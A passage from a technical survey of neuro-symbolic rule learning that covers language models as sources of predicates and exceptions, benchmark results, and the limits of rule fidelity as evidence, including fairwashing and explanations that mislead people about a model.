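Labels can also improve accuracy when data are scarce. In the addition task with 5% of the training pairs, NSIL got 87.8% of the sums right, while FFNSL, with a network trained on separate labelled digits, got 91.5%. With all the training pairs, the difference disappeared. FFNSL also avoids learning shortcuts from the final answers, because its rules never change the network, but this requires many labels. For the card game, the network was trained on 27,300 labelled images.

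A second task can sometimes replace labels. Suppose the network for the two bits also has to support a rule that gives 1 only if both bits are 1. A network that swaps the digits would read two 1s as two 0s and get the second task wrong. For the car, training examples in which the right action depends on whether there is a pedestrian would have a similar effect.

If neither option is available, one can at least try to detect the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues describe methods for identifying possible shortcuts, some of which use several networks. In the two-bit example, some networks might learn to read the digits correctly and others to swap them. All of them would answer correctly, but their disagreement about the digits would show that correct answers don't determine how the digits are read. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the networks could all have learned the same shortcut.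 Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective remedies that don't need many labels is still an open problem.

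## Language models as a source of predicates and exceptions

FFNSL depends on a network trained on thousands of labelled cards. Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, can already recognise a queen of diamonds with some accuracy, so they need far fewer labels. In a rule-learning pipeline, a vision-language model or an ordinary language model can do three jobs. It can propose the predicates, for example "the patient agreed". It can decide whether a predicate holds in each case. It can also write the rule or its exceptions, in place of a symbolic learner like ILASP.

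### Asking questions about images

Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, mainly use the model to decide which predicates hold. Their system, NeSyGPT, relies on a vision-language model called BLIP:

1. A person, or GPT-4, writes questions with a fixed list of answers, such as "which rank is this?" with the answers 2 to ace.
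2. BLIP trains on a few labelled images, using these questions and answers.
3. BLIP answers the questions for every image in the task. If an answer isn't on the list, NeSyGPT takes the listed answer with the most similar spelling.
4. The answers become facts, and ILASP or FastLAS looks for a short program that explains the labels.

With one labelled image for each of the 52 cards, BLIP recognized 98.3% of standard cards and 99.9% of the harder Captain America cards that had caused errors in FFNSL's network. NeSyGPT then learned the correct rules from ten labelled tricks, even with ten players. Like FFNSL, it can't learn reasoning shortcuts from the winners of the tricks.

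BLIP did worse on CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of images with up to ten objects, where it had to list the size, material, colour and shape of each object. After training on 9,000 images, it got the whole list right for 41% of images. The system still classified 86.3% of images correctly, because the rules depend on only some of the objects. Cunnington and colleagues also report an accuracy of 83.1% for the rules themselves, apparently measured on correct descriptions. If so, the rules were slightly more accurate on BLIP's descriptions than on correct ones, which suggests that the rules had been fitted to BLIP's mistakes.

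GPT-4 was less useful for the other two jobs. Its questions led to lower accuracy than handwritten ones. When it wrote the program in place of the symbolic learner, it did well on adding two digits but failed on the less familiar even-or-odd task from the previous section. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) similarly concludes that the field's main remaining problem is choosing the symbols and the program, rather than recognizing the symbols.

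### Concept-RuleNet

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, in *Concept-RuleNet*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use models for all three jobs:

1. A vision-language model looks at some training images of each class and lists visible features, such as "grid-like pattern of buildings".
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the class name and these features, and proposes symbols. These are statements that are true or false of an image, such as "rows of closely spaced houses".
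3. GPT-4o-mini combines up to three symbols into a rule and rates how well the rule implies the class, given the features from step 1. The system keeps rules rated above 0.7.
4. For a new image, a vision-language model called the verifier answers yes or no for each symbol. The probability it gives to "yes", relative to "no", is the symbol's score.

A rule scores as high as its weakest symbol, and a class scores as high as its best rule. The system then mixes this with the prediction of an ordinary vision-language model that uses no rules:

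final score = (1 − λ) · model's score + λ · rule score

In one example, the model gives a blood cell a score of 0.48 for "basophil", the correct label, and 0.52 for "eosinophil". The best rule for "basophil" scores 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the final score for "basophil" is 0.715, and "eosinophil" would need a rule score above 0.91 to rank higher.

Step 1 is the main difference from an earlier system, Symbol-LLM, which proposes symbols from the class name alone. For "basophil", using only the class name produced "presence of an allergic stimulus", which is related to what basophils do but can't be seen in a picture of one. With features from images, the symbols included "dark-stained basophilic nuclei".

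The accuracies below are for InstructBLIP, one of the vision-language models they tested. The last column adds negated symbols, in a version called Concept-RuleNet++.

| Dataset | Model alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet | With negated symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 11.55% | 13.56% | 18.09% | 21.43% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5.05% | 5.05% | 8.54% | 14.23% |
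| UC Merced (satellite images) | 41.33% | 48.00% | 57.33% | 58.12% |
| WHU (satellite images) | 14.28% | 14.28% | 20.40% | 21.52% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 52.13% | 52.65% | 53.21% | 54.15% |

Concept-RuleNet beat Symbol-LLM by about 5 percentage points on average across three models and all five datasets. But some of the scores are very low. BloodMNIST has eight classes, so random guessing would get 12.5%. Most of the BloodMNIST percentages are consistent with a test set of 199 images. If so, the gain from 13.56% to 18.09% comes from nine images. The best score on skin lesions was 66.33%, with a newer model and a medical verifier. About two thirds of the images in the full dataset show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would do about as well.

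Sinha and colleagues tested how much the features from images contribute to accuracy on UC Merced. Accuracy was 48.0% without them. Using them for the initial symbols raised it to 49.5%, using them to explore further symbols raised it to 55.1%, and using them to rate the rules raised it to 57.3%. Taking features from 90 images instead of 50 lowered it to 56.3%.

Accuracy was 49.3% when λ, the weight on the rules, was 0.3. It rose to 57.3% at 0.7 and fell to 48.0% at 0.9, where the rules got nearly all the weight. A rule that the system prints next to a prediction is therefore only part of the reason for that prediction, unlike in NeSyFOLD's hybrid model.

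GPT-4o-mini's rating in step 3 also replaces the counting that a learner like FOLD-SE-M does. No step counts how many training images satisfy a rule or how many of those belong to the right class, so a rule can pass because it sounds plausible for the class.

The negated symbols in Concept-RuleNet++ come from the rules for other classes and look like exceptions, but the printed formula joins each of them to a positive symbol with "or". A rule for farmland could then require "rows of crops, or no closely spaced houses", which a photograph of the open sea satisfies. To express an exception, the rule would have to require "rows of crops, and no closely spaced houses".

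### Turning text into facts

Text pipelines divide the work in a similar way. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025), one language model proposes predicates from a sample of texts and another criticizes them, for up to five rounds. A third translates each text into facts, so "A black formal shoe made of leather" becomes black(shoe_001), formal_shoes(shoe_001) and leather(shoe_001). The symbolic learner MAXSYNTH then searches for rules that balance length against errors.

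They tested this on made-up descriptions of shoes, which are or aren't suitable for business, and on Zendo, a game whose hidden rules concern relations between coloured pieces. Two hidden rules determined the labels in each task, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the accuracies were:

| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes and refines rules (Iterative Hypothesis Refinement) | 98.3% | 60.0% |
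| Model writes rules in plain English (HypoGeniC) | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Model supplies predicates and facts, MAXSYNTH learns rules | 88.3% | 81.3% |

Letting the language model write the rules worked best for shoes, where each predicate describes a single object. The symbolic learner was better at relations between objects. Each of the three runs had only 20 test descriptions, so small differences mean little. MAXSYNTH's rules contain no negation, so this pipeline can't learn exceptions.

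Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, describe a pipeline that can. Llama 3.3 70B turns short stories into facts and specifies which predicates the rules may use, and ILASP learns the rules from questions and answers about the stories. The system starts with a default about time, here in simplified notation:

`holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not terminated(F,T).`

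Whatever is true stays true unless something ends it. If John is carrying a football and walks to the kitchen, he is still carrying it there. If he then drops it, he isn't. ILASP has to learn what ends the carrying, for example:

`terminated(carry(P,O),T) :- happens(drop(P,O),T).`

People supply the default here, and the learner finds the exception. FOLD-SE-M has to find both.

Models can also check their predicates with a solver before the learner uses them. *ADVENT* (2026) has a language model invent predicates, then runs them in Prolog, a logic programming language, on some of the examples. This catches predicates that are too specific and fit only a few cases, which is a common mistake. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) uses models that handle images to propose general criteria, such as fur colour, and then to record facts, such as fur_golden(dog).

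### Legal and moral judgments

Many laws already have the form of a default with exceptions. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encode parts of the Italian Criminal Code, including this rule about an offender R, a victim V and an object C:

```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

Under Italian law, using force on an object to steal it is snatch theft, unless the force also hurts the victim, which makes it robbery. Dovier and colleagues wrote such rules by hand and used ILASP to learn more from past verdicts. They marked which rules were learned, because past verdicts in Italy are only suggestions and don't become part of the legal code.

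They decided against using a language model for the encoding after testing ChatGPT on a vague term. Whether a theft is a robbery or a snatch theft can depend on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body. ChatGPT wrote one rule that derives "tight adherence" from control over the object, and another that derives control from physical adherence. Together, the rules make any physical adherence count as tight, which removes the distinction between degrees. In the handwritten version, the solver gives an outcome for every possible degree of adherence, and evidence such as a photograph then rules some of them out.

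In the case-based method from the previous section, past cases act as exceptions to a default outcome. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, had a language model read the past cases and decide which factors they share with a new case. They tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as "insufficient income". Their approach did better than a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new application had many factors. The case-based method itself supplied the correct answers, so the test measures how well the model reads factors, not whether the outcomes match real decisions.

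People may still be better than language models at choosing the factors for real legal cases. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) cites research in which experts' lists of factors predicted outcomes better than lists found by language models.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, work with moral judgments from people. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for self-interest. They asked 101 people to respond with blame, support or neither, with each person judging 50 scenarios. Their system, COMETH, then works as follows:

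1. It groups scenarios about the same action if people's responses to them had similar distributions.
2. A language model looks for yes-or-no features that are common in one group and absent elsewhere, such as "explicit consent", and records which scenarios have them.
3. COMETH learns how strongly each feature counts for each group. It uses these weights to assign a scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common response.

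COMETH matched the majority response in about 60% of scenarios, averaged over three language models, compared with about 30% for the same models asked directly. However, this advantage depends on the prompt, because one model's accuracy when asked directly ranged from 41% to 64% across different wordings.

COMETH learns weights for features rather than exceptions to rules. Consent raises the score for a group in which most people support the action, but enough other features can outweigh it. An exception for consent would block the default no matter how many other features were present. One could get default rules by giving the same table of features to FOLD-SE-M, with the majority response as the class.

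One of the published examples also shows how annotations can go wrong. The features recorded for the scenario "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night" include "armed attacker", although the sentence doesn't say that the stranger was armed or attacking anyone. *Know Your Limits* (2026) finds that the most common error language models make when reasoning about legal texts is to add assumptions like this and treat an open question as settled. Formal solvers tend to make the opposite error and leave a conclusion open because the text doesn't state something obvious.

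### How a reading changes the exceptions

Suppose people judge five cases in which a doctor treats a patient, and a language model records whether there was consent, the treatment was urgent and the patient objected. On a narrow reading, "consent" means that the patient still agrees when treatment begins, and "urgent" means that the patient is in danger. On a broad reading, any earlier agreement counts as consent and any time pressure counts as urgency.

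| Case | Consent, narrow / broad | Urgent, narrow / broad | Objected | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine operation, nobody asked the patient | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | wrong |
| 2. Patient signed a form and still agrees | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 | acceptable |
| 3. Patient is unconscious and bleeding heavily | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | acceptable |
| 4. Patient signed a form, then said stop | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 | wrong |
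| 5. Nobody asked the patient, and the operating room is free for only an hour | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | wrong |

If the model reads both words narrowly, these rules fit all five cases:

```
wrong :- treats, not ab1.
ab1 :- consent.
ab1 :- urgent.
```

If it reads "consent" broadly, case 4 has consent too, and the exception needs an exception of its own:

```
wrong :- treats, not ab1.
ab1 :- consent, not objected.
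ab1 :- urgent.
```

If it reads only "urgent" broadly, cases 3 and 5 have exactly the same facts but different labels. Any program must now get one of them wrong. A learner that charges the same penalty for each error, and prefers shorter programs, drops the rule about urgency:

```
wrong :- treats, not ab1.
ab1 :- consent.
```

According to this theory, it is wrong to treat an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death. None of the people who judged the cases thought so. The labels were the same throughout, and the only change was in how the model interpreted one word.

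Facts omitted from a text cause a related problem. If a case description includes only that a surgeon removed a patient's appendix, a model may record consent because patients normally give it. If the model records nothing about consent, negation as failure treats consent as absent, and the rules classify the operation as wrong.

### Whose judgments the rules describe

Rules learned from human labels in this way relate those labels to the model's annotations, so they can fit the table perfectly and still be wrong about people's judgments. They also don't describe the model's own moral views, since the model annotated only whether there was consent or urgency, not whether the doctor acted wrongly.

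To describe a language model's judgments, a symbolic learner would need the model's own verdicts as labels. These verdicts may often have the form of a default with exceptions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas. In the basic versions, 19 leaned towards following the relevant moral rule, but adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking it. A symbolic learner could look for the details that reverse a verdict and write them as exceptions.

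If the same model supplies both the annotations and the verdicts, though, its verdicts may influence its annotations. A model that judges an action acceptable may be more likely to record consent, and the rule "acceptable if there was consent" would then fit partly because of that influence. Asking for the annotations separately, without showing the verdict, would reduce this influence but might not remove it, because the model could still judge the action while annotating the case.

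Even if the rules predicted every verdict, they wouldn't show how the model reaches its verdicts. A model could respond to the phrase "signed a form" without representing consent at all, and the rules would be the same as long as the phrase and consent occurred together. These rules are derived only from the model's answers, unlike rules read from a language model's attention features, which are derived from its weights.

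### Asking a model for the exception

Language models can also write rules directly. *RLJP* (2025) gives a model past cases with the same charge and has it summarize them as a logical rule for that charge. Such rules are hard to evaluate when the correct answer depends on human judgment. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this problem by using small artificial worlds in which a solver can check every answer.

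Each problem gives a model a default and several worlds of about ten objects, with lists of their properties and relations. Some objects break the default. The model has to write one formula that says which objects are abnormal, and the same formula has to work in every world. One of the defaults can be read as "everyone who reports to a manager has a desk, unless they are abnormal". Take two tiny worlds, with Cem as the manager in world 1 and Fay as the manager in world 2:

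| World | Person | Reports to a manager | Has a desk | Mentors someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | Ben | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | Cem | no | no | yes |
| 2 | Dia | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | Eli | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | Fay | no | yes | no |

The solver, Z3, puts the model's formula in place of "abnormal" and writes out the default for each person. The formula is valid if none of the resulting statements conflicts with the facts. Its cost is the number of people it makes abnormal. For comparison, the solver finds the smallest set of exceptions that would repair each world if it could pick them individually. Here that is Ben and Dia, so the minimum is 2:

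| Who is abnormal | Valid? | Cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no | | |
| Everybody | yes | 6 | 4 |
| Anyone who mentors someone | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Anyone who mentors someone and reports to a manager | yes | 2 | 0 |

Making everybody abnormal is always valid for a default like this, because the default then applies to nobody and nothing can violate it. It is also useless, because the default no longer implies that anyone has a desk. The last formula could fail in a new world. If Gus reports to a manager, has no desk and mentors nobody, the formula doesn't make him abnormal, and the default is violated again.

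In some problems, parts of the worlds are unknown. Suppose nobody knows whether Ben mentors anyone. The last formula is still valid in the "partial" version, which requires it to work for at least one way of filling the gap, but invalid in the "skeptical" version, which requires it to work for every way.

Batzoglou gave 600 such problems to eleven models available between January and March 2026, with one attempt each. Every problem also had five new worlds that the model didn't see. These are the results for six of the models:

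| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Valid on new worlds | Extra exceptions per world, shown | Extra exceptions per world, new | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
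| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |

"Extra exceptions" are those above the solver's minimum, averaged over valid formulas only. Size counts every operator, predicate and variable in a formula.

The best models nearly always found a valid formula for the worlds they were given, but many of these formulas failed on new worlds. The new worlds came from the same generator and should have been easier, because the original sets included worlds that Batzoglou had added to defeat simple shortcuts.

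The formulas failed in different ways depending on how much information was available. With complete information, 87% of Opus-4.6's formulas were valid on the new worlds, but those that worked on both the original and new worlds made 1.34 more unnecessary exceptions per world on the new ones. In the skeptical version, 49% were valid on the new worlds, but the increase in unnecessary exceptions was smaller, at 0.25 per world.

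GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum on the worlds it saw, but its formulas were several times as long as those of the other models. They probably describe the individual objects that broke the default instead of a pattern those objects share. On problems that several models solved, formulas at most as long as the one used to generate the worlds stayed valid on new worlds 85% of the time, while longer formulas did so only 28% of the time.

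Newer models, or models given more than one attempt, may do better. *ALBI* (2026) has a language model propose rules, tests them in Prolog and uses the results to guide the next proposal. Unlike an exhaustive search, this method isn't guaranteed to find a correct rule if one exists. More attempts could also make overfitting worse, because a model could keep adding special cases until the solver accepts its formula, and long formulas of that kind usually failed on new worlds.

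## How closely the rules reproduce the network's outputs

The usual evidence that extracted rules describe a network is their fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. According to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), fidelity remains the popular quality measure for explanations of whole models, despite several criticisms. High fidelity can be weak evidence, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree.

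### ERIC and NeSyFOLD

Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC, the earlier method that also learns rules from binarized kernels. For each kind of place, they trained VGG16 on 4,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000. They also used German traffic signs. NeSyFOLD's figures are averages over five runs, and these are the results without retraining:

| Images | Classes | Accuracy of NeSyFOLD's network | Fidelity, ERIC | Fidelity, NeSyFOLD | Accuracy, ERIC | Accuracy, NeSyFOLD | Conditions, ERIC | Conditions, NeSyFOLD |
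|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 52 | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 118 | 49 |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 171 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 208 | 131 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 626 | 418 |

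NeSyFOLD's rules have higher fidelity and fewer conditions than ERIC's on every task. However, ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its figures from its designers' papers, and the two methods were applied to different networks. For desert roads, driveways and highways, Townsend and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.6% for their network and 75.0% for ERIC's rules, while NeSyFOLD's network reached 89% and its rules 79%. NeSyFOLD's rules are more accurate, but they lose ten percentage points compared with their network, while ERIC's lose 8.6. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, both methods lose about four points. At least on these road scenes, NeSyFOLD's advantage in accuracy seems to come largely from better networks. Its networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

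Padalkar and colleagues also report an average fidelity of 0.78 for NeSyFOLD and 0.70 for ERIC. NeSyFOLD's average covers seven tasks, while ERIC's covers only the five in the table because the ERIC papers don't report fidelity for the other two. NeSyFOLD's average on those five tasks is 0.73.

With three rooms, five rooms and traffic signs, the difference in fidelity between NeSyFOLD and ERIC is no larger than the standard deviation across NeSyFOLD's runs. The difference is clearer for ten rooms, but NeSyFOLD's 0.46 depends on learning only from the images the network classifies most confidently. Without that selection, its successful runs probably reached about 0.38, close to ERIC's 0.39. The two-class task is therefore the best evidence that NeSyFOLD has higher fidelity. There is stronger evidence that its rule sets are shorter, since they are shorter on every task, mostly by a wide margin.

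### Agreement expected by chance

Suppose the network has accuracy p and the rules have accuracy q, and their errors are independent. With two classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

For bedrooms and bathrooms, the network is 97% accurate and the rules are 92% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.08, or about 89.5%, of images. The observed fidelity is 93%, only 3.5 percentage points higher. A second network with 97% accuracy and independent errors would agree with the first on about 94% of images, so it would have higher fidelity than the rules without explaining anything about the first network.

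With more than two classes, both can be wrong and still disagree. If errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong classes, the formula becomes

expected agreement = p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q) / (k − 1)

For the ten rooms, the expected agreement is 0.70 × 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.58 / 9, or about 0.31, if errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong rooms. The observed fidelity of 0.46 is well above that. But errors are probably not spread evenly, because an office looks more like a home office than like a bathroom. In the extreme case, where each room has a single lookalike that receives every error, the expected agreement is 0.294 + 0.174, or about 0.47, slightly more than the observed figure. The real expected agreement must lie between 0.31 and 0.47, and finding it would require a table of which rooms each model confuses.

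Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 0 for independent classifiers and 1 for perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of neural networks with those of people. For NeSyFOLD's bedrooms and bathrooms, κ is about 0.33. Because the rules make more errors than the network, the highest possible agreement is 95%, so κ can be at most 0.52.

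*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to interpret kappa, based on a classifier that copies another's responses with some probability and otherwise responds independently. By the paper's formula, the agreement between NeSyFOLD's rules and the network matches what we would expect if the rules copied the network on about 60% of images and were right on about 84% of the rest.

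They also estimate the uncertainty in kappa by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement and recalculating it. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and the intervals were especially wide for classifiers that were nearly always right. When they applied this method to published comparisons between vision models and people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

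### Agreement on the network's errors

It would be more informative to report how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce. In the notation used earlier for fidelity:

error fidelity = (number of i with N(x_i) ≠ y_i and R(x_i) = N(x_i)) / (number of i with N(x_i) ≠ y_i)

With two classes, the published averages are enough to calculate how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce. Let s be the share of images that both get wrong. The error rates are 0.03 for the network and 0.08 for the rules, so the share that both get right is 1 − 0.03 − 0.08 + s. Fidelity is the sum of these two shares, 0.89 + 2s, and setting it equal to 0.93 gives s = 0.02. On the 2,000 test images, the network therefore makes about 60 errors, and the rules reproduce about 40 of them and make about 120 others.

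The two-thirds overlap is far more than the 8% expected if the errors were independent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be between half and nine tenths, but even half would be good evidence that the rules capture something about this network's behaviour. Part of the overlap may come from images that most classifiers get wrong, such as a photograph of a bedroom that mainly shows a washbasin. One could estimate how much by counting how many of the same 60 errors a separately trained network makes.

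A test set with more of the network's errors would give a more precise estimate. Klein and colleagues recommend something similar for kappa, which is easiest to interpret when the reference classifier is right on exactly half of the inputs.

Townsend and colleagues argue that ERIC's rules show how the network "thinks", and they present three test images that the network and the rules misclassify in the same way. One is a street that both classify as a forest road, and the rule's conditions suggest this is because there are many trees and they hide the walls of the houses. Another is a forest road that both classify as a street, where people and the lack of grass trigger the rule. These explanations of the network's errors are plausible, but it would take a count over the whole test set, rather than three chosen examples, to show how often the rules fail to reproduce such errors.

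### The same outputs for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity would not show that the rules use the same information as the network. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x2 is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0. The model and the explanation always agree on the data, although the explanation leaves out the only input the model uses. The "tiles" and "bathtub" kernels in the twelve-image example had the same problem.

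Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. In a survey, law students rejected race and gender as grounds for a bail decision, and wanted a model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a model that did the opposite, and three rule sets that imitated it. They showed each of 41 students either the model or one of the rule sets, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

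| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rule set 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students trusted the model after seeing rule set 3 even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

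When six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking for separate rules for each race, only one trusted it. This suggests that part of the problem is giving people a single fixed rule set. However, the students could ask about race only because they already suspected it might matter. Someone reading rules about kernels may not know which omitted kernel to ask about.

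An explanation can also include information that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race. If so, the simpler model could predict COMPAS's scores fairly well even though COMPAS calculates them without using race.

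### Rule lists that make a model look fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show how a company could exploit imperfect fidelity. They define a model's unfairness as the difference between the shares of two groups, such as men and women, that receive a favourable prediction. Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) · share of disagreements with the model + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

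The parameter β sets how strongly the search favours lists that look fair, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. For each combination of settings, LaundryML produces 50 lists, and the company can choose the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The first predicted from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its unfairness was 0.13, while the best rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and still agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. The second predicted reoffending. Its unfairness was 0.17 and the rule list's was 0.080, but the list agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people. LaundryML also found suitable lists for other kinds of model, including a neural network.

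A small calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 250 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women. Its unfairness, the difference between those rates, is 0.13. A rule list that predicts a low income for 72 of those 250 men, and otherwise copies the model, has an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 96.4%. When the groups are the same size, a list with fidelity F can misstate the difference by up to 2(1 − F). This limit is 0.02 at a fidelity of 99%, but 0.184 at 90.8%, which is enough to hide the whole difference in this example.

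Very high fidelity therefore limits this kind of deception. An auditor who can run the model can detect it without the rules by measuring the difference between the groups directly. The danger is greatest when a company provides only the rules. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group used to fit the list, which might help detect a manipulated explanation.

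Default rules can be abused in the same way, because dropping an exception for a small group lowers fidelity only slightly. Exceptions can also be dropped without intent to deceive, as when a complexity penalty removed the exception from the three-input unit.

### Whether a partly wrong explanation is useful

Rudin's objection applies even if nobody manipulates the rules. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, someone who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either.

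Small networks can have short, exact explanations, as the three-input unit does, but Rudin would reply that such networks were interpretable to begin with. Her argument is about large networks, and the experiments on deep networks mostly support it, since accurate rules for the internal layers were either very long or impossible to find.

Anyone with access to both the network and the rules can catch some wrong explanations by running both on the same input and withholding the explanation if their outputs differ. For NeSyFOLD's bedrooms and bathrooms, this would happen on about 7% of images. The remaining explanations match the network's output but may still give the wrong reason for it, like the rule sets about bail.

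Rudin recommends using an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. NeSyFOLD's hybrid model partly follows this recommendation, since its rules are readable but the kernels beneath them are opaque. Without retraining, it is 5 percentage points less accurate than the network with two classes and 28 points less accurate with ten room classes.

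Rudin also suggests calling approximations of a model "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The term fits NeSyFOLD's rules when one uses them to describe the original network.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A simplified description of a network may match its outputs on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict each closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified how one attention layer represents the tokens and compared the outputs of the original and simplified models.

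One method kept only a few dimensions of the layer's representations. Another grouped the representations into clusters and replaced each representation with the centre of its cluster, much as binarization replaces an activation with 0 or 1. Researchers have long used clustering this way to extract rules from recurrent networks.

With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications keep coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the model needs for unfamiliar patterns.

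A third simplification made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A rule set could similarly make a network look more reliable than it is.

The effect was smaller in models trained to complete Java code. The simplified models were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on Java code with deeper nesting. The differences were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and 61% on the other languages.

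These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They also note that fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gap. But extracted rules probably have the same problem, because they use thresholds. In the two-unit example, poor lighting might halve an ordinary bedroom's activations from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.05. The network would still output "bedroom", but the bed activation would fall below the rule's threshold of 0.5, and the rule would switch to "bathroom".

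The fidelity figures for NeSyFOLD and ERIC come from test images in the same collections as the training images, so they don't measure this.

### Test images for the exceptions

Ordinary test images also reveal little about exceptions, because few images trigger any given exception. NeSyFOLD's settings for bedrooms and bathrooms allow an exception that covers 0.5% of the training images, which corresponds to about ten of the 2,000 test images. Deleting it could change the measured fidelity by at most half a percentage point, which is less than the one-point standard deviation between runs.

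Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *COCOLogic-V2*, built a set of real photographs that tests such details. It has ten rules about which objects a picture contains. One of them, "Empty Seat", is a default with an exception:

```
empty_seat :- chair, not person.
empty_seat :- couch, not person.
```

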